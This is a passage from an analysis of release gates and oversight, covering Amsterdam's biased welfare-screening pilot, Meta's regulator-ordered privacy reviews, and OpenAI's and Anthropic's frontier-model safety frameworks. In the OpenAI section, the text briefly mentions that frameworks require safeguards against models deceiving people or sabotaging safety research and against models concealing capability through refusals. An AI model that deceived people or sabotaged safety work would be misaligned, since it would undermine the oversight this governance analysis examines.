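The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The two criteria, which Pulitzer Center reports without figures, were whether the model was unbiased and whether it detected problem applications better and more fairly than caseworkers did.

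The model failed on both. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city built it to flag fewer, and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction.

| Who was wrongly flagged more often? | Caseworkers | First model | After reweighting | Live pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch or non-Dutch nationals | Dutch | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | About equal | Dutch |
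| Women or men | Women | Men, by 14% | Men | Women, by 22% |

The comparison with caseworkers is uncertain because accounts of the pilot differ. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two on bias. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison has to use caseworkers' results from an earlier period, with different applicants.

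De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, decided against it and told the city council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said it would have been very hard for him to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The pilot's result did determine what happened next, and a political leader outside the project team acted on it. But the pilot had already run its course by either set of dates, so his decision prevented a wider launch but came too late for anyone the model had already wrongly flagged.

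### Why the earlier tests gave a different answer

The extra flags arose because a much larger share of cases merited investigation in the old data than among ordinary applications. According to the figures for the first model, 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data merited investigation. Suppose that half of the training cases did, and that a score of 0.56 meant a 56% chance. If only 7% of live applications merit investigation, and nothing else differs, the same score means a chance of about 9%. The 7% is a rough guide, because it is the share that caseworkers flagged, but a cut-off that suited the old data would clearly flag too many people in the new. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off.

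The reversed bias is harder to explain, and the skewed data probably didn't cause it. If nearly everyone in both groups is blameless, a model with equal false positive shares in the old data should wrongly flag more non-Dutch people, because its false positive rate was higher for them. In the pilot, it wrongly flagged more Dutch people instead. Perhaps the team had fitted the new weights to the gaps in one set of past cases, and the correction was too strong for the people who applied in 2023. Staff judgments may also have contributed, since a flag counts as wrong only if an investigator finds nothing, and the caseworkers' own wrong flags also fell more on women and Dutch nationals, as the model's did in the pilot.

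Some of the difference may also be due to chance. Suppose half of 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in six. A larger pilot might have settled the question, but only by exposing more people to a model that might be unfair. De Koning said that the city could not "definitely" say the model wasn't discriminating. For a gate on a system like this, that is reason enough to stop, because the city had the burden of proving that the model was fair.

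### Whether the gates worked

Officials can fairly say that the tests worked. The first test found a bias, and the team had to respond. The pilot then found another bias, and the city gave up the project after spending an estimated €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city tested in stages, and the early stage put no applicant at risk. Many of the systems behind earlier scandals had no such test.

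To the Participation Council, the same events look like a failure. In March 2022, before the first bias results and about a year before the pilot, its members asked the city to stop, partly because they feared the system would discriminate. The city used their advice to improve the model, but at no point in the process could their refusal stop the project or require a written answer. Every gate tested whether Smart Check was fair and accurate enough. None covered the questions IJmker raised about what the city thinks of profiling and what it considers justified, which IJmker called "something you cannot put into a checkbox".

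Giving the council a veto would also have had a drawback. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers, whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Van der Vliet agreed that the caseworkers discriminated and added that the council had always said so.

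On balance the gates worked for the requirement they tested, but the city should have settled the council's objection before the pilot. It could have done this without giving the council a veto, for instance by having elected members read the council's letter and then vote on live use. The city has since agreed to part of what was needed. In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), a reply to the local court of audit sent seven weeks before Smart Check ended, the city's executive agreed that high-risk algorithms should come to it for approval. It also promised clearer rules on who must test for bias and when, and a discussion with the elected council about how far the city can rule bias out. The letter gives welfare recipients no part in the approval.

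Dutch experts still disagree about whether any such model is acceptable. In November 2023, the non-profit Algorithm Audit published *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), advice that accepts profiling welfare recipients for re-examination under strict conditions. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk-profiling algorithms and public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026). Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, has ruled out using AI again to evaluate welfare applicants.

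### What outsiders could check

Amsterdam released enough material for outsiders to describe the project in detail. After Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, filed a records request in January 2023, the city quickly handed over code and documents, and it later disclosed several versions of the model. Anyone with the model can see its inputs and score an invented applicant. But measuring how often it was wrong about real people also requires their records, which European data protection law barred the city from sharing.

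The two sides worked around this by having the journalists write the tests and city staff run them on the real data. The city sent back only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* calls this arrangement a first, as far as its journalists know. The totals covered eight characteristics, such as gender, citizenship and parenthood, in three datasets (training and test, pre-pilot, and pilot), for the model before and after reweighting. The journalists then published the totals and their code.

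These let them confirm the first model's bias, the effect of reweighting and the reversal in the pilot. They also found a higher rate of wrong flags for parents, which the city had missed. The city said afterwards that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children, so an outsider with only the city's bias report would not have found this.

The journalists still had to trust the city, which could have sent false totals. They saw no sign of that, and the totals largely matched internal reports that the city had not published. In practice, a bigger problem was that the city could not recreate its own split of the data into training and test cases. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, although the conclusions were the same. If the team had kept a hash of each dataset and model from the original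 tests, the journalists could have checked whether they were repeating the same test, and an enclave could have signed the totals.

Such access is rare. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment system based on five years of real decisions, notes that there are still comparatively few independent evaluations of AI systems in use by public bodies. Even in Amsterdam, the public record is out of date. The Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as "out of use", but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as fairer than the existing process and better than staff at judging applications. It does not mention that the pilot contradicted both claims.

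## Meta's privacy review under a regulator's order

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, must review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launching it. This duty comes from a 20-year order that Meta agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator. The order took effect in April 2020. Meta's gate is already compulsory, unlike the Smart Check pilot, which Amsterdam could have skipped, and the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, which are not yet in force. It also covers AI features, since a chatbot or a new model for ranking posts counts as a new or modified product.

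This is the second such order. In 2012 the company, then called Facebook, settled charges that it had let outside developers see information that users had restricted to a limited audience. That settlement already required a privacy programme and independent assessments, according to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the first order, and Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty and accepted stricter terms. In a related case, the FTC (2019) accused the data analytics company Cambridge Analytica of using deception to harvest personal information from millions of Facebook users.

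### What the order requires

Meta must carry out the review before it introduces a product, service or practice, and must document its decisions about the risks. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, a product that poses a material risk to users' information needs a more thorough review. Meta must also share its written reviews with an outside assessor, according to an FTC fact sheet. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must examine the material risks every quarter and certify that the company complies, which exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

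The assessor reports on the whole privacy programme, first after six months and then every two years. Meta chooses the firm, but the FTC must approve it and can remove it. The order requires the assessor to rely on its own fact-gathering, sampling and testing, and not mainly on what Meta's managers say, according to a copy of the FTC's announcement on OfferVault. Financial auditors have a similar rule that asking the staff is never enough.

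Meta's review is weakest on the fourth question, whether the result decides what happens next. Meta must have safeguards against the risks it finds, but the FTC's summaries include no level of risk at which Meta must cancel a launch. Recording a decision to go ahead would seem to satisfy the duty to document, much as a decision record did at the German IT provider.

### The first assessment

The consulting firm Protiviti examined the programme from 25 October 2020 to 22 April 2021. In quoting its report, Meta emphasises the finding that the "key foundational elements necessary for an effective program are now in place", while the FTC emphasises the finding that "substantial additional work is required and additional investments must be made". The two findings are compatible, because a company can set up a review department in six months without getting it to work consistently.

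Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, publicly summarised the report in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*. According to Protti, the report listed three areas for improvement: the privacy organisation needed a stronger role as an independent overseer, staff needed to document their compliance more consistently, and the company should automate more. Protti agreed with all three and described them as normal for a young programme of this complexity.

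### What the FTC alleged in 2023

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had failed to set up an effective privacy programme, and proposed to tighten the order. It argued that the number and seriousness of the gaps Protiviti reported created substantial risks to the public. It also alleged that Meta had misled users about two products.

The first allegation concerned the company's 2018 promise that an app would lose access to a person's non-public information after 90 days without use. Some apps kept receiving it until mid-2020. The second concerned Messenger Kids, a chat app for children under 13, in which parents were supposed to approve every contact. When a child using an Android device selected several contacts to start a group chat, the app did not check whether those contacts were approved to talk to each other. Separate errors let people add unapproved contacts to children's video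 calls.

These faults all ended before the programme's deadline of October 2020, so they can't show whether the new privacy review worked. They do show that a review has to examine the finished product as well as its design. The design of Messenger Kids was sound, and a reviewer who read it would probably have approved it. Only a test of the finished app, with several children and several sets of parents, would have exposed the error. Meta says that it fixed the Messenger Kids errors within a day of discovering them and that they affected about half of one percent of the app's users. But the group-chat error had lasted for about 13 months by then, so the quick repair is little evidence of how well anyone had checked the app before launch.

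### The proposed ban on releases

The most drastic proposal would have barred Meta from releasing any new or modified product, service or feature until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme fully complied with the order and had no material gaps or weaknesses. The existing review covers one product at a time, whereas this gate would have depended on the state of the whole programme.

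Meta (2024) objected that the FTC had not defined "material" or set a deadline for the assessor to check repairs. Taken literally, the ban would stop Meta from changing a colour or increasing a font size. A gap that affected only Instagram would block improvements to WhatsApp. Even a change that protected privacy would have to wait unless privacy was its only purpose.

These objections to the ban's breadth are strong. A narrower gate could block only the products that a gap affects and exempt changes that don't touch personal information. Meta also argued that tying its commercial success to the number of gaps would discourage people from reporting them. An assurance case has the same problem if every recorded doubt delays the release. The assessor would be under pressure too, since calling one gap "material" could stop launches across the company. But the FTC had already tried a privacy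 programme with outside assessments in 2012 and believed it had failed, so it understandably wanted a finding to have an automatic consequence.

### Meta's defence of the programme

Meta denied breaking the order. The order requires the assessor to look for gaps, so Meta argued that finding some can't be a violation. Protiviti had also judged the programme against good practice in the profession, a broader standard than the order. For example, the order requires privacy training for employees, but Meta extended it to interns and contract workers, and was then criticised over how many people had completed it.

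There is good reason not to treat the number of gaps as a score, since a strict assessor will find more than a lenient one, and a company shouldn't suffer for setting itself a higher standard. Meta goes further and says that the gaps show the programme "is working as intended". That doesn't follow, because the outside assessor reported these gaps. They show that the assessment works, but the programme's quality depends on how serious the gaps were and whether Meta's staff would have found them anyway.

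Meta also says that some of the findings concerned only how it documented its safeguards, not whether they operated effectively. Those findings still matter for a gate, because the order requires documentation and an assessor who arrives months later has little other evidence that a review came before a launch.

The later evidence is more favourable to Meta. Protiviti's first full two-year assessment, in 2023, found no gaps in the vast majority of safeguards, by Meta's account, and credited the company with "effectively addressing previous weaknesses". Meta adds that the assessor has since confirmed that every problem found in 2021 has been fixed, subject to continued testing. Meta also complains that the FTC published its allegations only hours before FTC staff were due to hear a preview of the 2023 results. If so, the FTC relied on a two-year-old report covering the programme's first six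 months when it could have heard newer results the same day.

### Where the case stands

Neither the FTC nor a court has decided whether the privacy review was effective, because the parties have spent more than three years arguing about who may change the order. Meta maintains that only the federal court that approved the settlement can change the order. That court at first declined to intervene. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, an appeals court ruled in May 2025 that the trial judge, Timothy Kelly, still had jurisdiction over the settlement, and sent the case back to him.

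According to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), part of a quarterly report to investors, the FTC concluded in January 2025 that it had the power to modify such orders, but in July 2025 it suspended its proceeding until the courts resolve Meta's challenges. The dispute continued in November 2026, when a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that the court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. So the ban on releases has never taken effect, and Meta remains bound by the 2020 version of the order.

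### What the blacked-out pages hide

The FTC's allegations include a heading, "Privacy Review", for the assessor's findings about the review, but nothing legible follows it in the public version. Meta (2024) answered the allegations in a separate 847-page document. Meta says in one heading that the review programme exceeds the order's requirements, "is Effective, and is Continuously Improving". Almost all the words are missing from the roughly ten pages of supporting text that follow. A reader can therefore see both sides' conclusions about the gate but not the evidence for either.

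Meta argues that only a "distinct minority" of its product changes affect privacy, and cites a figure from the 2023 assessment about its code changes, but the public version omits even this figure. The figure matters because someone has to decide which changes affect privacy before anyone reviews them. If an engineer wrongly marks a change as harmless, the review may never take place, and a file of completed reviews will not show that it was missed.

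What remains lets an outsider confirm that the review exists and that an approved firm examined the programme and found both progress and serious work left to do. It doesn't answer any of the four questions. To answer them, an outsider would need the reviewers' criteria, the dates of reviews and launches, a link between each review and the code Meta released, and the number of launches that a review stopped or changed.

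There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. Describing an open weakness could help someone steal data, and product plans are valuable to competitors. But Meta says the weaknesses from 2021 no longer exist, so the case for hiding them gets weaker each year. Totals, such as the number of launches that reviewers blocked, would not help an attacker.

Because of the secrecy, the public also has to take the company's summary of the 2023 assessment on trust. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, on subjects including data privacy and its outside investigation of app developers, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. A judge then ordered the company to pay $25 billion, as Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* reports. The verdict is a good reason to want the assessor's own words, though it doesn't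 show that Meta has misdescribed its privacy review.

### Automating up to 90% of the reviews

In 2025 Meta began to automate its privacy review. Internal documents described in NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks* (2025) show a plan to automate up to 90% of risk assessments, which cover privacy and other matters such as harm to minors. The roll-out accelerated in April and May.

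| | Earlier process | New process in most cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who identifies the risks | Human reviewers | An automated system, from the product team's answers to a questionnaire |
| How the team gets a decision | It waits for the reviewers | It receives an "instant decision" listing risks and requirements |
| Who confirms that the product is ready | The reviewers | The product team, which verifies that it has met the requirements |
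| When people review the project | By default | When it involves new risks or the team wants more feedback |

Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audits the automated decisions. The documents suggest a broader plan, since Meta was considering automating decisions about AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Meta's Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and user data in the European Union.

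Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, disputed NPR's description. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. In his account, people write rules in advance, such as a set of rules on deleting data, and a system applies them. Anything the system flags or the rules don't cover goes to a person. Sherman did confirm the questionnaire and the instant decision.

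Automation may well be an improvement for fixed rules. The 2020 order requires Meta to delete information, or separate it from the user's identity, within 120 days of the user deleting it. A program can apply that rule to every launch, which a busy reviewer may forget to do. The 2021 assessment listed better use of automation as an area for improvement, but it also listed a stronger, more independent privacy organisation. Letting product teams confirm their own compliance seems to move away from that second goal.

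Former employees worry most about this transfer of responsibility. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that the company judges them partly on how quickly they launch products. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive, who spoke anonymously, expected more launches with less scrutiny and therefore more harm. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought automated flags could cut duplicated work, as long as people checked the system.

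The defence that only low-risk decisions are automated is partly circular. Someone has to assess a project to know that its risk is low, and here the sorting depends on answers from the team that wants to launch it. A team that doesn't realise its feature reveals users' locations will answer "no" to a question about location data, and the system will then apply its rules correctly to false information. The Messenger Kids team would presumably have answered that children could talk only to approved contacts, because they believed it.

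Audits can catch such mistakes, but a small sample may miss all of them. Suppose Meta automates 900 of 1,000 reviews, and 18 of the 900 questionnaires contain an error that hides a real problem. If auditors check a random 5% of the automated decisions, there is about a 40% chance that they will pick none of the 18. They also have to examine the product itself, since the questionnaire alone won't show the error.

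Neither NPR nor IAPP reports how many decisions Meta audits or how often the auditors disagree with the system. The outside assessor, whether Protiviti or a successor, could find out. If the two-year cycle has continued, the first assessment to cover the automated process in full should end in spring 2027. For that assessment, the assessor could draw a random sample of launches, fill in the questionnaires independently, and count how often its answers would have sent a project to a human reviewer.

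## Release reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote their own release gates, and no regulator approves the people who apply them. Meta's assessor, by contrast, needs the FTC's approval. Both companies want to avoid releasing a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, for instance with a biological weapon, or that could work against its own developers. This ethical requirement is different from fairness in hiring or welfare.

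OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set release gates based on a model's dangerous skills. A high score on one of these skills means that the company should have extra safeguards in place before release, whereas a model that scores well on a fairness gate simply passes.

### Three episodes at the Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, a panel it shared with Microsoft, was supposed to approve models above a certain capability level before release. Three episodes from the GPT-4 period suggest that people could bypass the board or claim its approval without having it.

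In 2022 Microsoft tested the then-unreleased GPT-4 in a new version of its Bing search engine in India, before the board had approved the model. The Office of Senator Warren (2024) describes the episode in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, citing The New York Times. Microsoft first denied the test, then reversed its position after a former OpenAI employee spoke out and journalists followed up, which makes this the best established of the three episodes. The board's eventual review came too late for the people in India who had already used the model.

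Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter and biographer of Altman, described the second episode in 2025. In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner asked for the documents, which she could do only because she was a director, and found that the safety board had approved just one.

The third episode comes from a sworn video deposition that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no". The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

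The article also doesn't name the model. Other accounts identify it as GPT-4 Turbo but disagree about whether the board eventually reviewed it. If the board did, the gate worked, but only because an executive doubted what she had been told. Murati's testimony calls for some caution because she now runs a competing company, but she was testifying under threat of perjury about a conversation she took part in.

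Others at the company had also worried about Altman's reliability. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) summarises memos by OpenAI staff that the New Yorker's reporters called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Two of the people behind the memos, Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, later founded rival companies. Whoever is right about Altman, a release gate shouldn't depend on whether colleagues believe the chief executive.

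A dated record of each decision would have settled all three episodes quickly. Warren's office asked OpenAI for something similar: a list of every product that had bypassed safety protocols, and a flowchart showing who could veto a release and who could overrule that veto. The office also asked what capability threshold brought a model before the board, and raised concerns about GPT-4o, released in May 2024. A former employee had said the safety work on that model was "rushed and not very solid" because the company wanted to meet a shipping date. A board signature would not resolve that complaint, because it would not show whether the team ran the check in full.

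### How OpenAI scored GPT-5.3-Codex

By 2026 OpenAI was publishing much more about how it decides whether a model is dangerous. It released the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) with a model that writes software. A system card is similar to a model card but longer, and it includes safety results and describes the safeguards.

The framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and use of serious software flaws. OpenAI looks for three skills, with a test for each:

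| Test | What the model must do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | Covers isolated skills on pre-scripted paths |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit flaws in real web applications, consistently | Covers only web applications |
| Cyber Range | Carry out a multi-step operation on an imitation network | Lacks the active defences and clutter of a real network |

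GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it did not have proof that the model was that capable. It treated the model as High as a precaution because it could not rule that out.

Caution made sense because the rating depended on small differences and needed a margin for error. The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. It scored 87% on CVE-Bench, the test OpenAI uses for consistency, and the new model scored 90%, a difference of about one challenge. OpenAI also ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. The new model would have scored about 77% if it had failed all six missing challenges and about 92% if it had solved them all.

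OpenAI also counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, because a model that refuses to answer a dangerous question will look less capable than it is, and someone may later find a way to get the answer. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a deliberately safe answer to 8.3% of the questions in one biology test, so the rule can noticeably raise a model's score.

### The dispute over autonomy

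The High rating in cybersecurity led to a public argument about which safeguards the framework required. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the framework calls for special safeguards against a model with high cyber capability acting harmfully on its own, for example by deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI had apparently released it without the safeguards.

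OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the safeguards are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had completed the full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy.

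The reasoning behind OpenAI's reading is sensible, because a model that can break into computers but quickly loses track of what it is doing is less likely to cause a disaster unaided. But that doesn't show that OpenAI followed the rule it had published. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release. A clarification issued with the release is hard to distinguish from lowering the requirement after seeing the test results.

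The evidence on autonomy was also indirect. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI's system card describes GPT-5.3-Codex as suited to long-running tasks and capable of "sustained, coherent progress across long horizons". This description doesn't prove that the model has the kind of autonomy the framework means, but it makes it less obvious that the model lacks it.

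The weakest part of OpenAI's position is that it applied two standards of proof to one model. It cautiously assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out. But it also assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, which favoured release, although it had no definitive test for that either. The framework's extra safeguards depended on both assumptions.

### What California's law makes enforceable

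California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made this a possible breach of law instead of an argument about a voluntary promise. According to Nolan, the law requires major AI companies to publish a framework for preventing catastrophes and to follow it. A catastrophe here means an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Violations could cost a company millions of dollars.

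SB 53 lets a company decide what its gate requires, much as the EU AI Act lets a provider choose its own fairness threshold. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, remarked on "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company can adopt a safety plan of its choice and change it when necessary. But the company can't violate the plan or lie about it.

This makes the wording of a framework more important. A promise to take "appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to apply a specific safeguard when a model reaches a specific score. The law may therefore encourage vague frameworks, though it also gives outsiders a way to hold companies to precise ones. Requiring companies to publish changes before testing begins would help with both problems.

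OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The dispute had no official outcome when Nolan reported on it in February 2026. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### Anthropic's move from blocking to explaining

Anthropic's policy used to contain something closer to a true gate, a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. The company restated this commitment in an October 2024 announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. The third version of the policy, from February 2026, dropped the general form of the commitment.

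Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains why the company made its earlier promise to delay development conditional. If one developer pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may be no safer. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will still delay development and release until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained.

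The competitive argument has some merit, but any company in a race could use it, including a careless one. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* takes a similar view, favoring honesty about constraints over commitments a company won't keep, but warning that other developers may treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's current policy more often requires the company to explain a decision than to make a particular one. It mainly requires a risk report every three to six months, which describes the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining risks, and explains why the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, need to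 approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

The reports also don't follow the release schedule. Each describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. It must do the same within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

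Including internal models is a strength, because a model can cause harm inside a company before anyone sells it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes Model 2, an unreleased system in the August 2026 report. A gate at the point of sale would not have covered it. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for an earlier model, Mythos Preview.

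### Late evaluations and a channel for complaints

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed some lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished some evaluations three days late, and unclear requirements had caused problems with others. The delay probably didn't affect anyone's safety, but the disclosure is useful evidence that someone at Anthropic checked the test dates against the policy.

Outsiders know about the delay only because Anthropic chose to mention it, so they can't tell whether the list was complete. As a partial check, the current policy requires Anthropic to hire a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the main procedures. The review doesn't cover outcomes, so it could confirm that a risk report was on time without considering whether its conclusion was right.

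Employees can also report possible breaches, anonymously or by name, under Anthropic's noncompliance reporting policy. They can choose who receives the report, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, protect the employee from retaliation and update the board every quarter. If a report is substantiated and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly and "may" notify the public.

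The choice of recipients is sensible, since an employee who thinks the officer approved a release improperly is unlikely to want to complain only to the officer. But people outside the company don't learn how many reports there were or what happened to them. OpenAI's arrangement raised the same problem. OpenAI told senators that it had introduced an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, and Warren's office responded by asking how many reports the line had received and how many had reached the board.

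### When Anthropic must let a reviewer in

Anthropic intends to make external review a regular practice. Under its policy for a full review, the reviewer receives a nearly unredacted version of the risk report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving the report. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The reviewer judges whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

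The reviewing organisation, the people doing the work and their superiors can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewer's income and reputation shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to employ it, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

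However, a full review is required only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the model is highly capable. The officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust can determine that the redactions are that heavy. The Trust can also request a review at any time, which is a safeguard if it is willing to use that power. Otherwise the company decides when it needs an outside opinion, as Meta's product teams help decide which launches need a human reviewer.

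A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation of research plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and doubling the rate would raise it to 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

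The external reviewer may receive the report after the board does and has another month to comment, so the criticism can arrive when the decision is already in effect. This makes the review closer to a published second opinion than to a gate. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. Finishing it by then would make the review a possible gate.

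### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. In October 2025, it found that the redactions in a report on sabotage risks were justified on balance (METR, 2025). In May 2026, it judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026).

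Much of that criticism concerned a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and how finely the questions distinguished between answers. It also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys, since employees may sincerely misjudge how much AI has increased their output.

The next assessment used more kinds of evidence. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team examined performance data on released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of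 the current acceleration to help from AI.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models brought it down to 1.4. In the example of a ninefold yearly gain, an acceleration of 1.1 would mean an 11-fold gain, and 2.9 would mean nearly 600-fold. A threshold at exactly double is hard to apply with a measurement this rough, so the company's interpretation matters a great deal.

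*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

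The private sentence bore directly on whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, and readers of the public version could not tell how close the call was, though Anthropic could fairly reply that its best estimate was below two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but criticizes how the company judged and described its position.

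The public has to trust METR for much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment, and it fits the concern about a race, but it is hard to test because almost any detail about how a leading company does research could help a competitor.

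Anthropic's redactions are less of a problem because METR negotiated the right to disclose that they existed and to say whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. Its report includes a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Meta's blacked-out pages come with no such guide. However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

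### Assessors inside OpenAI

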